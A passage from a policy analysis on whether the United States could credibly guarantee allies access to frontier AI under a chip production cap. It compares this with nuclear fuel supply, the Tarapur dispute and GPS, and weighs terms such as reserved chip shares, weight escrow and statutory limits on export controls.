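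Under the US nuclear umbrella, Japan and West Germany gave up the bomb but kept the plants that could make material for one. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* includes Germany and Taiwan among the countries that used their bomb-making potential as leverage. A tight cap on chip production would limit the hardware allies need to keep a similar potential in AI, so they would have to give up more than Japan did. South Korea is a closer precedent because its agreements with Washington also barred it from reprocessing nuclear fuel.

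The US government has not adopted any version of the idea. Lawfare noted in February 2026 that the White House science office had not even suggested that partners would gain the capacity to train frontier-scale models at home.

### Cheap to keep and cheap to break

An access guarantee is easier to believe than the nuclear umbrella in one important respect, since keeping it would never require the United States to risk its own cities. The United States would have to give up some chips that American companies wanted and accept some added risk of leaks to China.

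The US would also risk less by breaking a guarantee of AI access than by breaking its nuclear guarantee. Abandoning Berlin would have shown Moscow how far it could push elsewhere, and Schelling thought America's reputation with its enemies mattered more than its reputation with its friends. An enemy would learn nothing as useful if a Dutch ministry got a new model three months late. A trade dispute or safety scare that would never threaten the military alliance could therefore be enough to interrupt AI access.

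The two promises also differ in how often allies rely on them. No enemy has used a nuclear weapon against an American ally, so nobody knows whether Washington would keep its word. Hospitals and ministries would test the promise of AI access every time they sent a request. Years of uninterrupted service would be evidence of reliability, and an ally that noticed a small breach could start preparing for a larger one. But constant use also gives Washington many chances to withhold amounts of service too small to be worth a quarrel. As with the Berlin Wall, officials who can read an obligation two ways will be tempted to choose the easier reading.

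An ally that lost US nuclear protection might never be harmed by the loss unless it was attacked, but losing the American model that runs its tax office would harm it the same day, even in peacetime. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites the June 2026 order as evidence that this risk is real.

### Delivery and mutual dependence

The American nuclear arsenal can protect many allies at once, but chips sent to Japan can't also go to Norway, and under a cap factories couldn't make more to cover the shortfall. Because chips become outdated quickly, the United States would have to keep its promise with every new shipment, as suppliers of nuclear fuel do.

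Repeated deliveries of chips, however, could make the American promise more credible. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of costly signal to Fearon's, including "installment costs", which a government pays over time. In its experiments, each kind made promises more credible when the costs were high. Giving up scarce chips year after year would be a high installment cost, so an ally would have good reason to take it seriously. The ally would also keep the chips it had already received, whereas protection by American troops ends when they go home.

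The United States could build nuclear warheads without Dutch or South Korean help, but it can't build today's AI chips without it. If the United States broke its promise of access, the four producing places could retaliate by withholding memory, machines or finished processors, which no ally could do under the nuclear umbrella. Their leverage is limited because, as Brookings points out, American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. Allies outside the supply chain, such as Portugal, would have much less to withhold.

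### Companies own the models

The president can order the use of American warheads because the government owns them, but AI models belong to companies. Even after Washington lifted its controls, the European Commission had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to Mythos, and made do with OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios. An ally therefore needs the company's agreement as well as the US government's permission. Companies can raise prices, retire models or refuse particular uses, and a promise from the president would not by itself prevent this.

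Commercial ownership also helps allies, because AI companies want foreign revenue and will lobby against restrictions that reduce their sales abroad. By contrast, American companies had no subscription revenue at stake when Washington considered withdrawing troops from West Germany during the Cold War.

### What access would not replace

The umbrella protects allies from other states, but many governments want sovereign AI partly as protection from the United States. CNAS (2026) observes that Washington's offers of partnership look less attractive during tariff disputes with allies. The nuclear parallel is only partial. Britain developed its hydrogen bomb partly to gain influence over Washington, but most allies accepted dependence because they feared the Soviet Union more than American unreliability. Governments that were seriously afraid of uncontrolled AI might accept a chip cap for a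 similar reason, but those that saw AI mainly as an industry would have little reason to.

Access also covers only part of what allies want from AI. CNAS (2026) quotes Britain's AI minister defining sovereignty as the state's ability "to have strategic leverage" that secures its access to the technology and its benefits. Permission to use someone else's model doesn't provide that leverage, or the profits, research jobs and influence over future systems that come with building one. South Korea didn't lose an export industry when it gave up pursuing nuclear weapons, but it hopes to sell AI, and guaranteed access to American models would not compensate it for losing that business.

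## What happened when countries relied on others for nuclear fuel and satellite navigation?

An access guarantee for chips would require yearly deliveries, which the nuclear umbrella never did. A closer comparison is with two things the United States supplied that foreign countries used constantly, enriched uranium for power stations and the Global Positioning System (GPS) for navigation. Users of both depended on American decisions, and Europe eventually developed its own uranium enrichment and satellite navigation.

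### The closed order book

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Most reactors need 2 to 3 percent, so enrichment plants raise the concentration. The same technology can raise it above 90 percent, which is enough for a bomb, so Washington offered other countries fuel in the hope that few would build their own plants. Three American plants met 70 to 100 percent of the non-communist world's enrichment needs between 1969 and 1979, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a Congressional Budget Office study (Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, 1983).

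The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency that sold the fuel, offered generous terms. According to a 1975 report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, the AEC aimed to assure fuel for a reactor's whole working life and charged foreigners the same as Americans. Agreements with foreign governments promised "equitable access" to the plants, and officials had told those governments that this meant first come, first served.

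In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began requiring uranium enrichment customers to sign eight years before their first delivery and commit to at least ten years of purchases. Customers who needed a first delivery between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had to sign by 30 June 1974. European utilities showed little interest until the final month, partly because they expected to buy from enrichment plants that Europe was planning. Then 33 requests arrived from Western Europe, probably because the oil crisis had led governments to plan more reactors and the European enrichment plants looked likely to be late. Signed contracts and pending requests came to 364,000 megawatts of reactor capacity, but the AEC could supply only about 320,000, so it stopped signing contracts in June.

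It then had to divide what was left, much as someone would have to divide chips under a production cap. The table gives GAO's figures and others calculated from them by subtraction.

| Customers | Pending requests | Firm contracts if first come, first served | Firm contracts the AEC gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Japan | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Western Europe | 33 | 1 | 6 |
| Others | 18 | 6 | 8 |

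The AEC abandoned its rule of first come, first served when supply ran short. Every American customer got a firm contract, but fewer than half of the foreign requests led to one. Japan had applied early but lost six places in the queue, five to France, Germany and Spain and one to a utility in Puerto Rico. South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands were also in the queue. During the suspension, the AEC signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran outside the queue, because President Nixon had promised them fuel.

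The other 45 foreign requests got conditional contracts, which would take effect only if regulators approved the use of recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. On 6 August 1974, three days before he resigned, Nixon assured these customers that the United States would supply them in any event. American embassies repeated the assurance. But the Office of the Historian's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, an internal government study from late that year, conceded that foreign customers "would clearly prefer the ability to contract" and warned that the uncertainty was driving them to other suppliers and to plants of their own.

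The government wanted private companies to build the next American plant. None made a firm commitment, and the United States accepted no new orders for four years.

### Europe buys its own fuel

European governments had started work on enrichment before the AEC closed its order book. West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain founded Urenco in 1970 to enrich uranium with centrifuges, and France led a second group, Eurodif, which used the older American method. Mahrenholz and Quasebarth write that Europe sped up construction in response to both the oil embargo and the AEC's closure.

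When the Department of Energy, which had taken over the plants, started taking orders again in 1978, it offered more flexible contracts but still lost customers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979) records an official named Voigt explaining why. Utilities had cancelled contracts for six German reactors and one Spanish one, worth about $1 billion. The Germans had moved to Urenco and the Spanish to Eurodif, although the European suppliers charged $20 to $30 more than the American price of $88.65 per unit of enrichment work, or roughly a quarter to a third extra. Voigt accepted that the German government had put some pressure on its utilities, but said the utilities had also told him they worried about getting their fuel out of the United States.

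The United States stopped taking new enrichment orders because it expected a shortage of capacity. The shortage never came, and it could probably have filled the orders it turned away. Voigt agreed with one of the commissioners that, given the forecasts for nuclear power, customers could not have used the fuel as fast as they had contracted for it. In 1975 the government let them postpone or cancel their contracts without charge. By 1983 the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed, and the United States supplied less than 60 percent of the foreign market.

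The AEC did the damage in 1974 by refusing new contracts, not by breaking signed ones. A promise of AI access could fail the same way if Washington honoured every existing chip order but refused an ally's order for the next generation.

### Tarapur

India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, north of Bombay, ran on American fuel under an August 1963 agreement. According to the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), a record of parliamentary debate, the United States would supply low-enriched uranium for the agreement's 30-year term, and India would use only American fuel at the station.

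In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. The plutonium came from another reactor, which Canada had supplied. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011) explains that the United States responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their restrictions. Congress then passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which barred nuclear exports to countries like India unless they opened all their nuclear sites to international inspectors, and gave existing customers two years to comply. India accepted inspections at Tarapur but not everywhere else.

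President Carter signed the act but wanted to keep supplying Tarapur. According to ThePrint, he pledged to make "every effort consistent with American law" to maintain deliveries. In April 1978 he overruled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports, and ordered the sale of more than eight tonnes. India asked for another 38 tonnes. In May 1980 the commission voted unanimously against these shipments. Brzezinski warned Carter in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* that reactions at home and abroad were strongly negative. Carter approved the fuel anyway. The House of Representatives voted to block it, but the Senate let it through by 48 votes to 46. According to a press report reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Carter had telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One during his re-election campaign.

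The arrangement still failed. The Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982) records that India's foreign minister told parliament the United States was unable to supply the fuel and had proposed in July that France do so. French fuel arrived in May 1983. France stopped supplying it when its arrangement expired in October 1993, and Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that some Indian officials suspected a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other suppliers filled the gap at times, but not reliably. According to World Nuclear News' *Russia signs fuel supply contract with India* (2009), two of the plant's reactors had run at half power for many months for lack of uranium. Russia could offer a long-term contract because the Nuclear Suppliers Group had lifted its restrictions on India in 2008. The United States,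 which had created the group in response to India's nuclear test, had lobbied for the exception.

The United States supplied Tarapur for less than two-thirds of the promised 30 years. A president who wanted to keep the promise had to contend with a law Congress passed 15 years after the agreement and a regulator he did not control. A presidential promise of chips would face the same risk unless it also bound Congress.

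Tarapur is weaker evidence about how Washington treats a loyal ally, because many Americans thought India had broken its side of the bargain first. India replied that it had kept to the agreement on Tarapur and that Congress had changed the terms. An access guarantee could easily produce a similar quarrel. If chips were diverted from an allied data centre to China, Washington might treat it as a breach of the guarantee's terms, while the ally blamed a crime by one of its companies.

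The cutoff did not achieve its purpose. India found other fuel for Tarapur, kept refusing inspections at its other sites, and built most of its later reactors to run on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment.

### A fuel bank that nobody has used

These disputes led to proposals for a reserve that no single supplier could withhold. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, called for a fuel bank in 2009. The Diplomat (2019) describes the bank as a backstop for the commercial market. A country that was sure of its fuel would have less reason to build a plant that could also make bomb material.

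The IAEA now owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, stored in a warehouse at Oskemen in eastern Kazakhstan. That is enough to make reactor fuel that could power a large city for three years. Donors, including the United States, the European Union, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, pledged $150 million to set up this fuel bank and run it until 2036. The agency's board approved the project in late 2010, but the first uranium arrived only in October 2019.

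According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*, a country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel any other way. It must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement in force and be in good standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India could not have used the bank for Tarapur because it had neither signed the treaty nor opened all its sites to inspection. The bank protects countries from a supplier's commercial failures and from political quarrels, but not from a dispute over whether they are following the nuclear rules.

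According to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, the company that operates the bank said nobody had asked for the uranium since it arrived. This may only mean that the ordinary market works, since several companies in different countries now sell enrichment and a customer that loses one supplier can usually find another. The bank might still reassure a small country, but it is untested, and a dispute that cut off several large customers at once would soon empty it.

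### Who would give up enrichment?

The bank's rules do not require a country to renounce enrichment. The United Arab Emirates did so in a separate agreement with Washington in 2009, promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. In return, it got access to American nuclear technology. *U.S.-UAE Nuclear Cooperation* (Stein, 2009) reported that the Obama administration and some leaders in Congress saw the promise as an important precedent for later agreements. American officials called the promise the "gold standard".

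The UAE gave up relatively little. It had no enrichment plant to close, and it wanted to show that its reactors would be peaceful while Iran, across the Gulf, was enriching uranium. It also protected itself. The agreement lets it ask for new terms if Washington offers another Middle Eastern country a better deal, and its nuclear company signed fuel contracts with suppliers in several countries, including France and Russia.

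Few governments followed the UAE. Beese (2015), in a master's thesis on the negotiations, finds that no agreement between 2009 and 2015 repeated its commitment, although Taiwan's 2014 agreement contains a similar ban. Taiwan relies on the United States for its security more than almost any other buyer of reactors, so it could not easily refuse. South Korea's 2015 agreement left open the possibility of enrichment with American consent.

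Countries probably refused mainly because the exchange was a poor one. They could already buy fuel from several suppliers, partly because Europe had built its enrichment plants in the 1970s, so an assurance of supply added little, while renouncing enrichment would close off an option for decades. Countries with their own uranium hoped to earn more by selling it enriched, and some countries with nuclear-armed or hostile neighbours did not want to rule out a technology that might help them build a bomb. Many developing countries also objected on principle. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology, but the plan let existing suppliers keep their plants while others gave up the chance to build one. Developing countries saw this as a second division between haves and have-nots.

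Washington could not insist on the promise, because governments that disliked its terms could buy reactors from Russia, France or South Korea, which did not ask for it. Few allies would have that choice with AI chips, since the only large alternative to American designs is Chinese. But a cap would require more of allies than Washington asked of the UAE, because Taiwan and South Korea would have to limit factories they already run and earn money from.

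### GPS and Galileo

GPS satellites broadcast precisely timed signals, and a receiver works out its position by comparing signals from several of them. The US military built the system, and civilians anywhere can use it free. Under a policy called Selective Availability, which began on 25 March 1990, the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate so that enemies could not exploit it. According to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, an American government briefing note, civilian positions were off by around 100 metres as a result. An error of that size hardly matters to a ship in mid-ocean, but it is too large for a driver looking for a street.

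The US government could adjust the error it added to civilian GPS signals at any time. It removed the error in September 1990 for the Gulf War, when many American soldiers were using civilian receivers, and restored it in July 1991. In 1996 it announced that it would end the policy within ten years. President Clinton ended it at midnight on 1 May 2000. The White House's *Statement by the President Regarding the United States’ Decision to Stop Degrading* (2000) said this would make civilian positions up to ten times more accurate. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected rival theories about the timing, including that it was meant to help Vice President Al Gore's election campaign. Foreign users benefited from the decision but had no say in it.

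By then the EU was planning its own system, Galileo, which the European Commission had proposed in 1999. Aircraft, ships, phone networks and banks were coming to depend on satellite signals for position or exact time, and European governments did not want them to rely on a foreign military system with no guarantee of service. The end of Selective Availability had improved the signal, but the United States still controlled it, and a later president could have brought the error back. European governments also wanted a share of the growing market for satellites and receivers. The Pentagon lobbied against Galileo, partly because an enemy might use it in a war. President Chirac of France warned that without such projects Europe would become a vassal of the United States. EU governments approved Galileo in March 2002.

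Galileo's expected cost was a little over €3 billion, with private companies paying much of it. The companies and the EU could not agree on who would bear the risks, so in 2007 the EU took on the full cost. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, 17 years after the Commission's proposal. By then the EU had spent about €10 billion.

The two sides had settled their main dispute much earlier, in June 2004, when the United States and the EU agreed on a common civilian signal design that would let one cheap receiver use both systems. The EU also moved Galileo's encrypted government signal away from the frequencies of a new American military signal, so American forces could jam Galileo in a war zone without jamming their own. Europe had not yet launched any Galileo satellites, so a credible plan to build its own system was apparently enough to make Washington negotiate about how the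 two would work together.

In September 2007 the United States decided to buy its next generation of GPS satellites without the equipment for Selective Availability. According to *Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website, this would make Clinton's 2000 decision permanent and remove a source of uncertainty for civilian users. That decision had depended on later presidents agreeing with him, but no president can use Selective Availability on a satellite built without it. American forces can still jam signals in a particular area.

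Europe kept using GPS after it built Galileo. Most new phones use both, along with Russian and Chinese satellites. When Galileo failed for almost a week in July 2019, most users didn't notice because their devices kept working with the other systems.

### Why AI access is harder to secure

A country that loses its fuel supplier has time to respond. A reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, and its owner can store spare fuel for years. Tarapur kept operating while diplomats argued over its fuel supply. A country can't stockpile computing time or a hosted model's future answers. A stored copy of the model's weights would be the nearest thing to a fuel reserve. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a producing state can withdraw access to frontier models within days, and the June 2026 cutoff took hours.

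Enriched uranium is also a standard product. French fuel could replace American fuel at Tarapur once engineers had made it into the right shape. Replacing an AI model can mean retesting everything built on it, and the substitute may be unable to do the hardest tasks.

GPS also differs from AI in that a satellite signal can serve another million users at no extra cost, so the United States never had to choose between American and allied users. Under a cap on chip production it would have to choose, as the AEC did with enrichment. The AEC's treatment of foreign orders is therefore a better guide than GPS to how the United States might treat its allies. In 1974, most foreign requests for enrichment did not get a firm contract.

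AI also becomes outdated much faster than nuclear fuel or satellite navigation. The uranium that reached Kazakhstan in 2019 is still good fuel, while a language model from 2019 would be almost useless to a ministry today. GPS satellites often work for more than a decade, and Galileo was still worth having 17 years after it was first proposed because satellite navigation had changed fairly slowly. At the growth rates that Woodward and Rogoyski estimate, the cost of leading-edge AI would rise between 32-fold and about 525-fold in five years. Growth may slow well before then, and an ally may not need the very best model. But if a government responded to a cutoff by starting a programme on Galileo's timetable, the technology it set out to build would be long outdated by the time it was ready.

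A production cap would also weaken access to alternative suppliers, the protection that worked best for fuel and navigation. German utilities could turn to Urenco, India could turn to France, and phones could switch between satellite systems. But an ally could not escape a chip shortage by building another factory, because its chips would count towards the same capped total. The United States would also lose less by being unreliable. In the 1970s it lost fuel customers to Europe, but with chips rationed, American companies could sell everything they were allowed to make even if foreign buyers no longer trusted the US government.

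## What would a guarantee need to contain to be believed?

A production cap would leave allies with few other suppliers, so the terms the United States offers would matter more. Leicht identifies three risks in importing AI and a remedy for each. He warns governments not to confuse the risks, because being able to switch vendors does not protect against a cutoff, and building a national model is a very expensive way to deal with a price rise.

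| Risk | How it happens | Leicht's remedy | Effect of a chip cap on the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising prices | A supplier charges more or stops offering its best version | Contracts and software that let users switch models | Switching still works, but every model runs on rationed chips |
| Squeezed supply | A supplier moves computing power to its own training runs or domestic customers | Suppliers in many places, and some domestic compute | All suppliers draw on the same limited output |
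| Outright cutoff | The supplier's side turns access off altogether | Secure national sites for defence uses, and a friendly developer just behind the frontier | Both need chips that the cap makes scarce |

Squeezed supply is the hardest of these to prove. A supplier can move computing power from Japanese ministries to an American training run and blame a shortage that no contract covers. Leicht therefore wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with the big developers. These would set what the government itself receives and the conditions for contracts that local companies sign.

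An outright cutoff, if short, seems to do the United States much less harm than Leicht expects. He thinks a cutoff is very unlikely because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. But Washington ordered one in June 2026, and Anthropic was offering Fable 5 worldwide again less than three weeks later.

### How reliable would access have to be?

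An invented example shows what an ally should look for in a guarantee. Suppose American AI is worth 100 a year to an ally after costs, while AI of its own, less capable but under its control, is worth 70. If Washington cuts the ally off, it has to make do with a fallback worth 20. When the chance of a cutoff in any year is p, access is worth on average

100 × (1 − p) + 20 × p = 100 − 80p.

This is more than 70 when p is below 37.5 percent, so on these numbers an ally could sensibly rely on a supplier that failed it one year in three.

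But cutoffs are most likely when countries need AI most. In a war, or a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Washington would want scarce chips for itself and would worry more about who was using its models. Suppose one year in ten is a crisis in which the ally needs AI five times as much as usual, and that the chance of a cutoff is 5 percent in a calm year and 80 percent in a crisis. The plain average is 12.5 percent, which looks safe. Weighted by need, nine calm years count as nine and the crisis year counts as five, so the figure is

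(9 × 5% + 5 × 80%) ÷ 14 ≈ 32%.

Access still wins, but only just. Small changes to the example have very different effects.

| Change to the example | Cutoff chance, weighted by need | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 32% | Access, narrowly |
| Two crisis years in ten | 47% | Own capability |
| A guarantee that prevents every cutoff in calm years | 29% | Access, a little more clearly |
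| A guarantee that halves the chance of a cutoff in a crisis | 18% | Access, comfortably |

A guarantee that Washington kept in calm years but ignored in a crisis would barely help. A better fallback would help more. If the fallback were worth 40 instead of 20, access would remain the better choice until the chance of a cutoff reached 50 percent.

The example assumes that each cutoff lasts a year, but the one in June lasted 18 days. It also assumes that the ally's own AI never fails, although it would probably run on American-designed chips. Nobody knows the chance of a cutoff in a crisis, which is the number that matters most.

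### Four terms of assurance

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to seek standing assurances like those that countries use to secure energy and defence supplies. These assurances should include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. The two don't draft these terms, but the June order is a useful test of each.

Published criteria would have forced Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to say which one Fable 5 met. In June he gave Anthropic no details. But criteria only constrain officials if they are measurable, and "a risk to national security" would fit almost any capable model.

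Consultation takes time, and Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Officials who believe an attacker is already exploiting a model won't wait to consult the Dutch government. A realistic clause would let Washington act first in an emergency, but the order would expire automatically unless Washington consulted its allies within a few days. The British could then have shared what their AI Security Institute had learned from helping to test Fable's safeguards.

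Even if the June order had spared Japanese and Dutch users, Anthropic would probably have shut down Fable 5 for everyone, because it could not check its users' nationality. An exemption for allies is therefore useful only if the company already has verified allied customers on separate accounts. It must cover both the developer and the companies that resell its models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses using the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic.

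Another risk is that Washington can demand concessions in return for exemptions. Woodward and Rogoyski expect that it may ask states to limit technology cooperation with China, or to buy particular products, to keep their access. An ally should therefore want the guarantee to list every condition and rule out new ones.

Remedies are the most difficult of the four terms. A refund doesn't help a hospital whose software has stopped working, and an allied government would struggle to get even that from an American court. The best remedies would take effect without any action by Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest "fallback purchase rights", which would presumably let a customer buy elsewhere if its supplier failed. With chip output capped, there might be nothing else to buy, so the cap agreement would have to allow for such purchases.

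### Limiting the Commerce Department by law

A president could easily make a promise of restraint and later abandon it. The executive order of 2 June 2026 said that nothing in the relevant section "shall be construed to authorize" compulsory licences for new models. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed export controls using powers that he claimed under older law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the controls a stark contradiction of the order's sentence, but the two are legally compatible because the sentence only prevented officials from reading a new power into the order. A useful guarantee would have to limit the older powers.

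A guarantee written into a treaty or a statute would be stronger than a presidential promise, because a Commerce Secretary could not set it aside with a letter. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate and would carry great symbolic weight, but a later Congress can override it in American law, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. A statute is easier to pass but also easier to repeal. Repeal still takes a public vote and usually months of debate, during which an ally could prepare.

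The nearest thing to a draft is an American bill that was not written for allies, the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", under these conditions:

- A provisional order could take effect immediately but would lapse after at most 45 days.
- The developer could demand a hearing, with a decision within 30 days, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.
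- A final order would need a written finding with reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding.
- Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them.
- No official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way.

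Under these rules, Anthropic would have received reasons and a list of conditions in June, but the cutoff might not have been any shorter. A provisional order issued on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, while the actual order ended on 30 June. The bill would also bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds.

The bill has gaps that matter more to allies than to Americans. Its ban on other kinds of restriction applies only when officials act on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, so he might argue that the ban didn't cover his letter. Even under the bill, the Secretary could restrict a model for "categories of persons", which could mean all foreigners. Only the developer has a right to a hearing, and the Secretary need only consult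 an official in his own department. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after a government request, and a company that has agreed to such a request is unlikely to sue over it.

The bill also covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, so the bill would not protect access to those. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower it.

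A statute written for allies would need to apply regardless of the reason officials gave for restricting access, define the models it covers by their capabilities rather than the compute used to train them, and let allied governments demand a hearing themselves. That would be a lot to ask of Congress, because it would give foreign governments a right to contest American security decisions.

### A reserved share of the chips

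The agreement that created the cap could also set aside part of each year's output for allies. In the earlier example of 10 million H100-equivalents a year, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would together receive about 700,000 if governments divided chips by economic size. A fixed share protects an ally against reduced supply better than a promise of fair treatment, because the ally can count the chips it receives.

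The agreement would need to define an ally's share in computing power, because an ally promised a number of chips could receive them all in old models. It would also need delivery dates, since a year's delay matters in a technology that changes this quickly, and a price no higher than American buyers pay. If a factory fire or an earthquake cut output, deliveries to every buyer should fall by the same proportion. The agreement also has to include future generations of chips, or Washington could honour existing orders and refuse new ones, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1974.

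Enforcement would be strongest at the factory. Taiwan could refuse to license exports of finished processors until TSMC had set aside the allied share. But TSMC makes these chips to Nvidia's designs for Nvidia to sell, so it could not simply deliver them to an allied government. The American government could pressure Nvidia, and its export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Taiwan could therefore withhold chips from American buyers, but it would need American cooperation to supply them lawfully to anyone else.

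A reserved share would not have restored access to Fable 5 in June 2026, but it would have given allies chips to run other models on, provided they had bought them earlier and kept some capacity free. A reserved share is weakest in a long crisis, when an American president would be under great pressure to give American buyers priority for every new chip. By then an ally would at least own the chips delivered over several years.

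### Data centres on allied soil

American companies already run many data centres in allied countries, and a guarantee could require more, but who operates the machines matters more than where they are. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made this point to the Commerce Department from the American side. It recommended American-run cloud services for countries that are not close allies because the operator can check customers, record how they use the machines, and revoke access. A company that sells chips outright can no longer see or control how they are used once they cross the border. For an ally that wants a guarantee, the same comparison favours buying the chips.

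IFP suggests reassuring governments that worry about their sovereignty by putting the data centre in their country or by using confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while the chip is processing it. A tax office could then use an American company's machines without letting the company read its files. Confidential computing would protect secrets well, but it would not guarantee that the service keeps running.

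Neither measure would have helped in June, because the order applied to foreign nationals everywhere. Fable 5 would have stopped running in a Rotterdam data centre at the same time as in Virginia.

A local site gives its host some physical control, which a contract could strengthen with a step-in right. Governments often include these rights in agreements for privately run infrastructure so that they can take over if the operator stops providing the service. After a cutoff, Dutch engineers could take over the American company's machines in the Netherlands and run another model on them. They would need the administrators' credentials, some practice, and chips that nobody could disable remotely, but many supporters of a cap want remote disabling built into every new chip. Even with a contract, taking over an ally's property would be a hostile act and might discourage later investment, so the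 right is more useful for deterring a cutoff than for responding to one.

### Copies of the weights

An ally that held a current model's weights on its own machines could probably have kept using the model in June, because doing so would not have required any new export. The American government applies a similar principle to its own national security bodies. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a presidential memorandum from that month that directs these bodies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

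Developers are unlikely to hand over their models freely, since these are their most valuable asset, but they might accept escrow. The developer would store an encrypted copy of each new model in the ally's country, and a third party would keep the key. If the ally lost access for longer than an agreed period, say seven days, the keeper would release the key to the ally. The parties could also divide the key so that any two of the developer, the ally and the keeper could open the copy together. Business customers have long used escrow for ordinary software in case the supplier goes bankrupt.

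With a seven-day limit, the keeper would have released Fable 5 on 19 June, and allies would have had it for the last 11 days of the cutoff. This assumes that Anthropic had deposited the model before the order, which came three days after the model's launch. But according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the June letter required a licence for transfers within a foreign country as well as for exports, so a keeper in Tokyo might have needed Lutnick's permission to give the key to a Japanese ministry. A keeper with any business in the United States would have hesitated to act without that permission. Commerce would have to license the release in advance, and only a statute could stop a later Secretary from cancelling that licence, so escrow would still require limits on the department's powers.

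The ally would also need machines ready to run the model. Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 AI chips for its Kimi K3 model, and serving a whole country would take many such groups. A government could use these chips for less urgent work, such as research, and switch them to running the model after a cutoff. But under a tight cap, keeping enough of them available would be expensive.

### Chip-making as leverage

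Allies could also rely on their ability to retaliate. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how states gain power by controlling the hubs of global networks such as financial messaging and the internet. A state can cut others off from a hub (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect). Woodward and Rogoyski apply this idea to frontier AI, treating a few companies' models and clouds as the hub, and describe the June order as closing a chokepoint.

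The panopticon effect deserves more attention in a guarantee than it usually gets. A foreign ministry that uses an American-hosted model every day gives the host a detailed record of its worries and plans. A promise of uninterrupted service would not stop American agencies from seeking that record, and might make it more complete. An ally would need a separate promise of confidentiality, which confidential computing could partly enforce.

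The producing countries have their own chokepoints in lithography machines, memory and contract manufacturing, which are suited to retaliating against a long and serious breach. They would have been of little use against the June cutoff, which lasted 18 days. Existing factories keep running when ASML stops shipping new machines, so a Dutch embargo would have taken many months to hurt American AI companies. Withholding Korean memory would have worked faster, but it would have cost SK hynix and Samsung a great deal of revenue in a dispute over two models.

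Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment five days after the order, observes that many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. It concludes that without trust, assurances matter less than mutual leverage. But it also warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because its customers will then find other suppliers. Finding them would be slow for EUV machines and quicker for memory, which Micron also makes.

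A cap could make this leverage last longer. If allies consented to it for only two or three years at a time, Washington would have to keep them satisfied to renew it. The agreement could also provide that if the United States withheld chips it owed South Korea, Korean and Taiwanese factories could together make the same amount above their quotas. Because a binding cap leaves factories with idle capacity, they could do this within months, without new construction. The extra production would weaken the limit Washington had wanted.

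This remedy is probably the most credible one available, because the countries owed chips would help to enforce it. But it has serious drawbacks. The factories would still need American designs or a competent substitute, and an ally such as Norway would depend on Taiwan and South Korea to act on its behalf. Taiwan would hesitate to use it against the United States, which it relies on for its defence. If the cap did reduce the danger from AI, allies would also be loosening a safety measure to win a dispute over supply.

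### The exception for dangerous models

No government would promise to supply every future model regardless of its capabilities. The United States would have even more reason to refuse if chip production had been capped for safety, since such a cap is based on the assumption that some AI is too dangerous to build or spread. Any guarantee would therefore include an exception for dangerous models. If Washington alone could decide which models were dangerous, it could use the exception to withhold any model it wanted.

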